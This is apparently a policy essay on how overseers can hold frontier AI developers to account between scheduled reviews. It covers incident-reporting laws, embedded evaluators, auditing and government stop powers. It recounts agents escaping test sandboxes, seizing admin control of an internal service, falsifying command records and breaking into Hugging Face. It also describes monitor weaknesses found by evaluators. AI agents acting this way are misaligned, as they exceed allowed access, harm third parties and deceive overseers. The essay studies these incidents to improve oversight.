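# Holding AI developers to account between scheduled reviews

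## What scheduled reviews of AI developers cover and what they miss

AI developers are the companies and public projects that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of the outside scrutiny they face comes at scheduled reviews, which are assessments or votes whose date is set in advance. For example, a developer reviews its safety policy once a year, publishes an annual report, and has directors whose seats come up for renewal on known dates. A developer's overseers are those with a recognised right to question, restrain or remove it or its leaders, such as a regulator, a board, a trust or an electorate.

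Anyone who reviews a company like OpenAI once a year will find different models each time, and a good deal may have happened in between. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Eleven weeks later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described how the company had held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

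### What is on the calendar

The main document under review is usually a safety framework, a company's written policy on which dangerous abilities it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a typical example, covers three areas (biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research) and sets two thresholds in each. A model at the "High" threshold needs safeguards before release. A model at "Critical" needs them during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified them. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI has committed to reviewing the framework at least once a year.

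Most of the other scheduled checks are also yearly. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to review their published frameworks at least annually. They must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. Meetings with officials have no standard interval. OpenAI must also publish an annual report on progress towards its charitable mission, under its agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the corporate restructuring that those agreements allowed, estimates that the first report was due around the end of October 2026.

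Under Delaware law, corporations elect directors every year by default, although they may divide their boards into classes that serve for up to three years. OpenAI's operating company is incorporated in Delaware, and only OpenAI's nonprofit foundation can appoint the company's directors.

A reviewer can hold a developer only to what it has written down, and most developers have written down rather little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 54%. The frameworks use phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" when describing major decisions, including whether to pause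 development, so an outsider often cannot tell whether a company kept its word. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. The scores cover only written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it writes, but an outsider with no access to the company has little else to review.

### A yearly review that slipped

OpenAI last updated its framework on 15 April 2025, so the next review was due by April 2026. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain pointed out that the text was 17 months old and wrong on basic facts. The framework does not reflect OpenAI's restructuring into a company and a nonprofit, or the fact that the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board. OpenAI promised only to review the document and "potentially" update it, and a review that changed nothing would leave no public trace. But it is hard to believe that a careful reviewer in April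 2026 would have left the wrong corporate structure in place.

On 28 May, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, written to meet the Californian and European rules. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the older framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. It matters which document contains a promise, because a developer that breaks its own framework can face fines of up to $1 million per violation under California's SB 53, as Stelling and colleagues note, though what counts as a violation remains unclear. The new framework mostly concerns models already in use outside the company. Several of the stricter promises, including the one to stop development at Critical, appear only in the old one.

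OpenAI also fell behind on a second promise. Version 2 of the framework contains no safeguards for Critical models, a gap OpenAI had justified by promising to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework because it had found that Astra might have reached Critical for cybersecurity. The breach described below was its other reason, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI released Astra on 3 September as its first Critical model. It had strengthened its protections by then, but Not For Private Gain had complained before the release that the company was improvising them. OpenAI's post of 18 November describes safety reviews at every stage from training to release but announces no new version of the framework, and the company appears not to have published one by early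 December.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) gives both accounts.

### The Hugging Face incident, May to July 2026

Late reviews matter more when a lot happens between them, as it did in the summer of 2026. AI agents at OpenAI (models that work through long tasks on their own, using software tools) got out of the closed environments where the company was training and testing them. In July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

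| 2026 | Inside OpenAI | Outside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training runs start leaving one another messages on an internal service | Agents use a Hugging Face user's exposed credential |
| About 26 May | An internal team sees some of the messages and some forbidden internet access | |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to a cybersecurity test and find the message board. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop | |
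| 4–6 July | The service crashes. Responders find that agents had gained administrator-level control, take the service offline and add new restrictions | The software's maker learns of the flaw |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume | |
| 8–13 July | Agents reach the internet again | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16–17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is safe | Hugging Face announces the breach |
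| 19–20 July | A new alert leads staff to the connection. They halt the test | OpenAI tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publishes its first account | The public learns whose agents they were |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model chiefly involved | |

OpenAI staff knew part of what had happened eight weeks before the public knew any of it, but they did not understand its significance. OpenAI writes that when the tests resumed on 7 July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know of the message board or understand why it mattered, although responders had identified it ten days earlier. The company's understanding continued to change after 21 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first saw the incident as a security problem and only later as one of misalignment,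 meaning that the models had pursued their tasks by means nobody intended.

Outsiders learned of the breach from its victim, Hugging Face. The company disclosed it on 16 July and said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, without knowing who was responsible; OpenAI named its own models five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is a fair description of the alert of 19 July, but staff connected the alert to Hugging Face only the next day, when the two companies compared notes and found that they were looking at the same stolen credentials.

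More details emerged in September, again from outside OpenAI. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reported his findings and OpenAI's reply that it had already disclosed the 13 May event. Researchers told Reuters that the probing went beyond what OpenAI had described, and OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties had reported them.

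OpenAI commissioned an outside analysis from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, which published 91 pages on 26 August. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That excludes the sightings in May and the decision of 27 June, which an overseer would most want someone independent to examine. OpenAI concedes in its own report that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents.

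The whole affair took place between the framework review due in April and the annual report due in October, so completing both on time would have changed nothing. A review before release would not have caught it either, because the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and it did so during the kind of test that provides the evidence for such a review. The Safety and Security Committee has overseen the investigation since July, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes.

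Anthropic, like OpenAI, found some incidents late. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 of its own test transcripts and found three cases, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search, which was not part of a scheduled review. Incident-reporting duties are one answer to this problem because they run from the event rather than a set date.

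### Acting before the next date

Accountability requires more than learning of trouble. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gives the usual definition in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007): someone must explain and justify their conduct to a forum that can ask questions and pass judgement, and they may face consequences. Rosenbacke and colleagues also distinguish explanation from consequences when they propose that developers attach a named person to every major decision. They argue that such a record makes people answerable, but that if nothing can follow from it, "the name is decoration". OpenAI has explained a good deal since July, in a technical report, a conference talk and a series of updates, but this leaves open who could have imposed consequences and on what basis.

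Between reviews, an overseer can act in four ways. It can *ask*, by demanding answers, documents or data. It can *restrict*, by letting work continue under conditions, such as a ban on tests that have a route to the internet. It can *stop* a training run, a release or a system already in use. It can *remove* the leaders who made the decisions. An interim intervention is any binding step of this kind taken before the next scheduled review.

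OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has used at least two of the four. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in a 2026 trial that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that its questions had delayed a model on many other occasions. People outside the companies have much less power. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything.

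Unlike the other moves, removal falls on people, and it normally needs a ground. A misconduct ground allows removal only for a proven wrong, such as a crime, dishonesty or a breach of duty. If a chief executive tells the board that a model passed a safety test when she knows it failed, the board can dismiss her once it can prove the lie. A performance ground allows removal for poor results or lost confidence, with no wrong proven. Suppose the chief executive is honest and follows every procedure, but the company's models still escape from their tests three times in a year. The board can't remove her for misconduct, but it can remove her for performance if it decides that three escapes are enough.

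The decisions at OpenAI fall somewhere in this area. On-call staff let a test continue after an alert, and the company restarted its tests two days after finding a serious compromise. Not For Private Gain argues that the evidence strongly suggests the hack was foreseeable and avoidable. It also asks whether the company met its duty to consider only its mission in safety decisions, but does not claim to have shown a breach. An overseer that could act only on misconduct would have to establish a breach, using records mostly held by the company. If it could also act on poor performance, it could start from the undisputed facts that OpenAI's agents attacked another firm and that OpenAI took a week to realise it.

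Rosenbacke and colleagues would be wary of judging leaders on results when nobody has proved wrongdoing. They want reviews to judge the decision rather than the outcome, by checking whether those in charge disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered warnings in writing. They warn that judging by outcomes alone encourages surgeons to keep their death rates down by refusing sick patients. Similarly, a chief executive who loses her job whenever a test goes wrong has a reason to run fewer tests, or to look less closely at the ones she runs. But judging a decision requires seeing how it was made, and the only detailed public account of the 27 June decision is OpenAI's own.

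## How overseers learn of trouble between reviews

Before an overseer can use a warning, something has to go wrong, someone has to notice and report it, and the recipient has to understand what the report means. At OpenAI in 2026, one team saw some of the agents' messages in late May and incident responders found the message board on 27 June, but the company did not link its agents to the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July.

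### Where warnings get lost

Some trouble develops too gradually for anyone to report it as an event on a particular day. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of how often OpenAI's o3 model remarked that it might be under test. The rate rose from 2% to over 20% during one phase of its training. A model can also behave worryingly halfway through training and show no trace of it at the end, so tests of the finished model miss it.

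Developers mostly rely on automated monitors, often AI models themselves, to read what agents do and flag anything suspicious. OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal traffic. However, that small gap included the cybersecurity tests from which agents attacked Hugging Face, where the monitors that read the models' reasoning did not run. Records of agents' activity can also be wrong. METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack and estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had used tricks that made the recorded commands differ from the ones they ran.

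A flag then has to reach a person who can act on it. Filters may discard it first, and much monitoring runs only after the agent has acted. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic has acknowledged not extensively testing the stages where its system summarises flags and people review them.

The last step is the hardest to fix with a rule, because the recipient needs expertise. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, compare the US government's AI Safety Institute's $10 million budget in 2024 with the $4 billion that Amazon alone invested in Anthropic. They also warn that a broad or vague duty to report can swamp an agency with poor reports, leaving it no better informed.

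### Incident reports to governments

California, New York and the European Union each require developers to report serious incidents without waiting for a review. The legal database Counsel Stack reproduces the reporting section of California's SB 53, and the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) contains New York's version. The EU's AI Act sets the European requirement, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains the details.

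| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, a new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| What starts the clock | The developer discovers the incident | The developer concludes that an incident has occurred, or has enough facts for a reasonable belief | The developer learns that its model was involved |
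| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both American laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours and require the developer to tell the police or another suitable authority. An ordinary report need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved a model used internally.

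Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026) sets out fines that apply only to large developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller companies that train equally powerful models have the same duty to report but do not face these fines. The maximum fine of $3 million is 0.6% of annual revenue for a company just above the threshold.

New York's reporting deadline is harder to delay than California's. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) points out that a company cannot always wait for its investigation to finish, because a reasonable belief is enough to start the reporting period. If both laws had applied to what OpenAI's responders found on 27 June, New York's deadline would have fallen on 30 June, eight days before the agents began breaking into Hugging Face. California's would have fallen on 12 July, when the break-in was nearly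 over.

But neither clock would necessarily have started, because the definition of a "critical safety incident" is narrow. Loss of control over a model or theft of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but that term refers to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. California's definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Agents that falsified their own command records arguably met the deception condition. But the developer, which has an obvious interest in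 the answer, is the first to judge whether they showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Outsiders can't easily check that judgement. Both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws, so nobody can find out through a records request whether OpenAI filed one. California will publish anonymised summaries once a year from 2027, and New York from 2028. Members of the public can also file reports, so Hugging Face could have reported the break-in itself. However, the two offices only have to review developers' reports.

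Gailmard and colleagues recommend that mandatory reporting start with clearly defined, severe events, and that voluntary reports cover the rest, to keep costs down and encourage candour. Under that approach, reporting the June discovery, which could have prevented the July attack, would have been voluntary. Regulators elsewhere collect reports of near misses because they arrive while there is still time to act. New York's office may add reporting requirements by rule, and a panel advising California's governor proposed in November that the state widen its reporting duty and cut the deadline to 48 hours.

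The European rules come closer to covering an incident like this one. The AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code sets specific deadlines. Developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. They must then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident. An attack on another company's servers would probably fall under the five-day rule even if nobody was hurt. However, OpenAI did not connect its models to the break-in until 20 July, so the five days would have started no earlier than that. It is also unclear whether the duty covers a research prototype that was never put on the European market.

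### Employees who speak up

Employees can report a danger to overseers even when their managers do not want to hear about it. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to each person who reports through it, and pass these reports to directors every quarter. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

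California's protection leaves out many people who might see a problem. An engineer on a product team may not qualify, and CalMatters reported that the governor's panel recommended extending the law to contractors and former employees. Protection also helps only people who recognise a danger. According to OpenAI, the staff who knew most in June advised that the test need not stop, so they had no warning for a manager to suppress.

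### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded assessment places independent evaluators inside a developer, usually in its offices, with roughly the access of an employee who does similar work. They can test live systems, question staff and read internal records. Other industries have long used similar arrangements. The US nuclear regulator, for example, stations at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant.

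METR carried out the first embedded assessment of an AI developer in March 2026. Charnock and colleagues describe how one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. An agent could change a single setting to make its activity appear to come from a program the monitors did not cover. The monitors also missed everything that agents delegated to sub-agents, and simple jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its instructions) reliably worked on them. Anthropic fixed the sub-agent problem within a day of hearing about it. METR called some of the weaknesses "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so testing the models from outside would probably not have revealed them.

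The second assessment, at OpenAI, came after the harm. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days on site but spent six. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to review, and delegated much of the work to AI agents that were often unreliable, at a cost of roughly $400,000. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. OpenAI could redact almost any non-public information from the report.

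Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised outsiders more access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to hosting an outside team with "ongoing access", desks and company laptops. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea.

How long evaluators stay matters a great deal, because an audit's conclusions can become misleading "within days or weeks" as the systems change (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, *Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026). Evaluators could instead return whenever something important happens, but they would often depend on the developer to tell them, which is the same problem the reporting laws have. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend a continuous presence, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The evaluators would control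 the text, and the developer could redact sensitive details but not findings that merely embarrass it. Evaluators would take serious or unresolved concerns to a senior safety employee, then to the board or a similar body, and in exceptional cases to the government.

These arrangements currently rest on contracts and public promises. The EU Code requires signatories to have qualified external evaluators test their models, but evaluators can do that without entering the developer's offices. If a developer ends an embedded assessment early, the evaluators may have grounds to complain under their contract, but a regulator may have no rule to enforce.

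### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on what the administration calls "Super Intelligence". It commits each company to four layers of checks. The company monitors its models, partly to make sure they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. An internal team checks that the monitoring works. An external auditor or evaluator checks it independently, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

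The companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have the board committee review their compliance by the same date.

If the companies follow through, directors should hear about failures from someone other than the managers responsible for them. That would have been useful at OpenAI, where it remains unclear whether anyone told the board's safety committee about the agents' earlier escapes. But the accord sets no deadline for reporting a particular incident, and the companies need not publish the audits or send them to the government. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties and puts no agency in charge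 of compliance, as the National Law Review explains. It also does not define who counts as independent.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Several American proposals would give private auditors a formal role in regulation. In most, the state would set safety outcomes and license independent verification organisations, private bodies that compete to certify that developers meet those outcomes. Supporters argue that these organisations understand the technology better than government agencies and can update their standards faster. Connecticut has enacted a pilot with up to five such organisations, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require the largest developers to hire licensed ones. Illinois will require large developers to commission annual independent audits from 2027.

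The main objection is that the developer usually chooses and pays its own auditor. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that this gives auditors a financial reason to be lenient. Competition among auditors could make this worse, since a developer with five to choose from can avoid the one that failed its rival. Even an evaluator the developer doesn't pay can face pressure if the developer controls its access. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies so that they will be invited back.

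One remedy is a pooled fund that developers would pay into, perhaps in proportion to their size. The fund would pay the auditors, so a harsh report would not cost an auditor its fee. New York already collects money from developers in a similar way. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires a large developer to pay a "required share" before it may operate a frontier model in the state. New York has also launched a research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, that will evaluate advanced AI systems and help the state review developers' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

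A pooled fund does little to relieve the pressure Saurous described if the developer still decides whom to let in. The California panel suggests that state officials assign auditors to companies, which would address the pressure more directly because a developer could not drop an auditor for being strict. The panel also wants the state to license auditors and revoke the licences of those who lose their independence. But assignment needs enough auditors to choose from, and few organisations can do this work. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, thinks METR comes closest to being able to do all of it.

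The Institute for Law & AI prefers mandatory liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risks loses its own money, so it has a reason to inspect carefully. Insurance should work best for incidents like the Hugging Face attack, where the damage can plausibly be priced. The incentive weakens for the largest disasters, because an insurer's losses stop at the limit of the policy.

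Even a well-paid and properly assigned auditor depends on what the company shows it. Brundage and colleagues rank audits on four levels of assurance, and an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. They place the best current practice at the first level and consider the top two not yet feasible.

### Seeing without the power to stop

Embedded evaluators can look where the developer has not and explain what they find to non-experts. They also provide a second account of events. If someone from METR had been working at OpenAI on 27 June, an overseer would not have to rely on the company's description of why the test continued. That could matter a lot to a board deciding whether to fire executives for poor performance.

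Evaluators have no authority of their own. Leicht accepts this and argues that it is partly a strength, because government officials inside private companies would be more intrusive. In his scheme, evaluators would have the phone number of someone in government who could intervene, but "the government still needs to make a discrete decision". He also sees a risk of capture, since evaluators who get on well with a company's staff may become reluctant to confront them. He thinks a government mandate would help by making their access depend less on the company's goodwill.

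The evaluators' influence therefore depends on who listens to them. Anthropic fixed the sub-agent problem quickly, but METR's public report describes no formal way to escalate the matter if the company had refused. Evaluators may also have little time to act. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and its agents were on the internet again the next day. An evaluator who objected to the restart would have had about a day to persuade someone with the power to stop it.

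## What governments can order between reviews

Governments, unlike evaluators, can compel a company to act. Some now have stop authority, the power to halt a training run, a release or a running system. The European Union gained such powers on 2 August 2026, when enforcement of its AI Act began for the most capable models. The US government had already forced two models offline in June, using a law meant for exports. California is considering its own shutdown power.

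### Four steps under the EU AI Act

The AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe, including American and Chinese ones. Its strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, whose failures could do harm across the EU. The European Commission enforces the rules through its AI Office, and Articles 90 to 93 give it a sequence of steps:

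1. A scientific panel raises an alert. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Under Article 90, it can alert the AI Office when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. At least a simple majority of the panel must agree, as Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* explains.
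2. The Commission requests information. Article 91 lets it demand the documents a developer has to keep, and anything else it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. The request must give a purpose and a deadline.
3. The AI Office evaluates the model. Article 92 allows this if the information is not enough to judge compliance, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work.
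4. The Commission requests measures. Under Article 93, it can tell the developer to comply with the Act, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission does not have to take every step. For example, it can request information without an alert. It can tell a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Article 93 sets no such condition for taking a model off the market, even though that is the harsher measure. The Commission need only consider it "necessary and appropriate". The AI Office can also start with a "structured dialogue", and if the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter.

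Article 93 uses the word "request", but a developer that does not comply can be fined under Article 101. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, the same as for failing to report incidents, and it also applies to withholding information or access. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. The developer can respond to the preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

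The Commission's procedural rules, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), allow much deeper access than METR and Redwood Research had at OpenAI. The Commission can demand a model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access the developer's employees have. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers are doing.

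The Commission's fastest power, set out in the same regulation, is to order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the measures can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act, meaning that the evidence points to a breach at first sight. The rules took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. A developer might challenge this power in court because it appears only in the Commission's procedural rules, not in the Act's own articles on enforcement.

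Keeping a model off the market would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because an unreleased prototype did most of the damage. The regulation gives a market ban only as an example of what the Commission can order, so the Commission could perhaps order a developer to pause its tests instead. But that depends on whether the Act covers such prototypes.

A recall works differently for AI models than for cars. Under EU law, a withdrawal stops a product from reaching more customers, while a recall applies to products customers already have. If a model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can do both by switching off access. OpenAI switched off access to ChatGPT in Italy in 2023 after the country's data protection authority objected to how it handled personal data, and restored the service about a month later. If a developer has published a model's weights, users can keep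 their copies whatever a regulator orders.

### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission has publicly used only its power to request information. It sent the first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but this must be too late, because Borak (2026) reported the requests on the 26th in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. More than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests. The questions covered security, external evaluations, the monitoring of released models, copyright and training data. By early December there was no public sign that the Commission had evaluated a model under Article 92, restricted one or fined anybody.

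Four months is not long. The Commission calls private compliance talks its "first tool of choice", so it may have obtained changes that outsiders can't see. It also has few people for harder cases. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

Politics may also slow enforcement. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports both this warning and an appeal from researchers and campaign groups for the Commission to use its powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the appeal, thinks the first three to six months, which end in early February 2027 at the latest,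 will set the tone for years.

### How the US government took Fable offline

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order directing a group led by the National Security Agency to design a voluntary testing scheme, under which developers would give the government access to new models for up to thirty days before release. The order rules out mandatory licensing. Before the scheme existed, the administration had restricted new models from two companies.

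| 2026 | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models, Mythos only to selected partners | |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars access by foreign nationals. Anthropic switches both models off for everyone | |
| 25 June | | News outlets report that the White House has asked OpenAI to limit the release |
| 26 June | The government lets a group of US organisations use Mythos again | OpenAI releases the model to around 20 companies that the government has approved |
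| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls | |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable worldwide | |
| 9 July | | OpenAI's date for the public launch |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards so that the general public can use it. The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on a Friday, three days after the release. It barred all foreign nationals from using the models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties for not complying, Bloomberg reported in *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*. Anthropic could not check users'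 nationality in real time, so it turned the models off for everyone.

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export, effective immediately. The department had regularly used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. They normally concern specific buyers, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

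Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two legal provisions that the letter cited. One covers military-intelligence uses by people from a limited set of countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered all foreign nationals. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Both require an "export", and someone who uses Fable over the internet receives only its answers, not its weights or code. The department's own rules suggest that merely making it possible to access a technology does not count as releasing it. The government could respond that rivals can copy Fable's abilities by training their own models on its answers. The essay describes the order's legal backing as "novel and uncertain".

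The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) is somewhat more generous in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. He finds the legal framework at least plausible on its face, because export rules cover information that people need to develop controlled items such as cyberweapons, and some of a model's answers might qualify. But he points out that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if the controls already covered it.

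No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech sued on 23 June (The Next Web, 2026). But its lawyers at Spencer Fane said the company dropped the case once access returned.

### The reasons given and how the order ended

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complains that the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public account of the government's case, which Rozenshtein summarises. According to Sacks, a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown that users could get around Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic refused when the administration asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks said the weakness enabled a cyberweapon to work.

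Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes something far smaller. According to the company, Amazon's researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested whether eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit, and all eight could.

The company nevertheless trained a new automated filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models, to share information about serious jailbreaks quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for government testing.

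### A request to OpenAI

Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked but did not order OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners while the administration built its testing scheme. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The administration reportedly wanted intelligence agencies to find potential threats before hostile governments and criminals could use the model (TechSpot, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's own tests had put the model below the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

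The limits lasted about two weeks. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. A source told Axios that the administration had then given the company permission to go ahead. A White House official disputed this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide the timing of releases.

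This is formally correct, but OpenAI had just seen what happened when Anthropic refused a similar request. De Mooy (2026) suspects in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that companies comply because resisting would be worse for them. If so, the Fable order gave the government influence over releases that its own executive order says it does not control.

### Acting under unpublished standards

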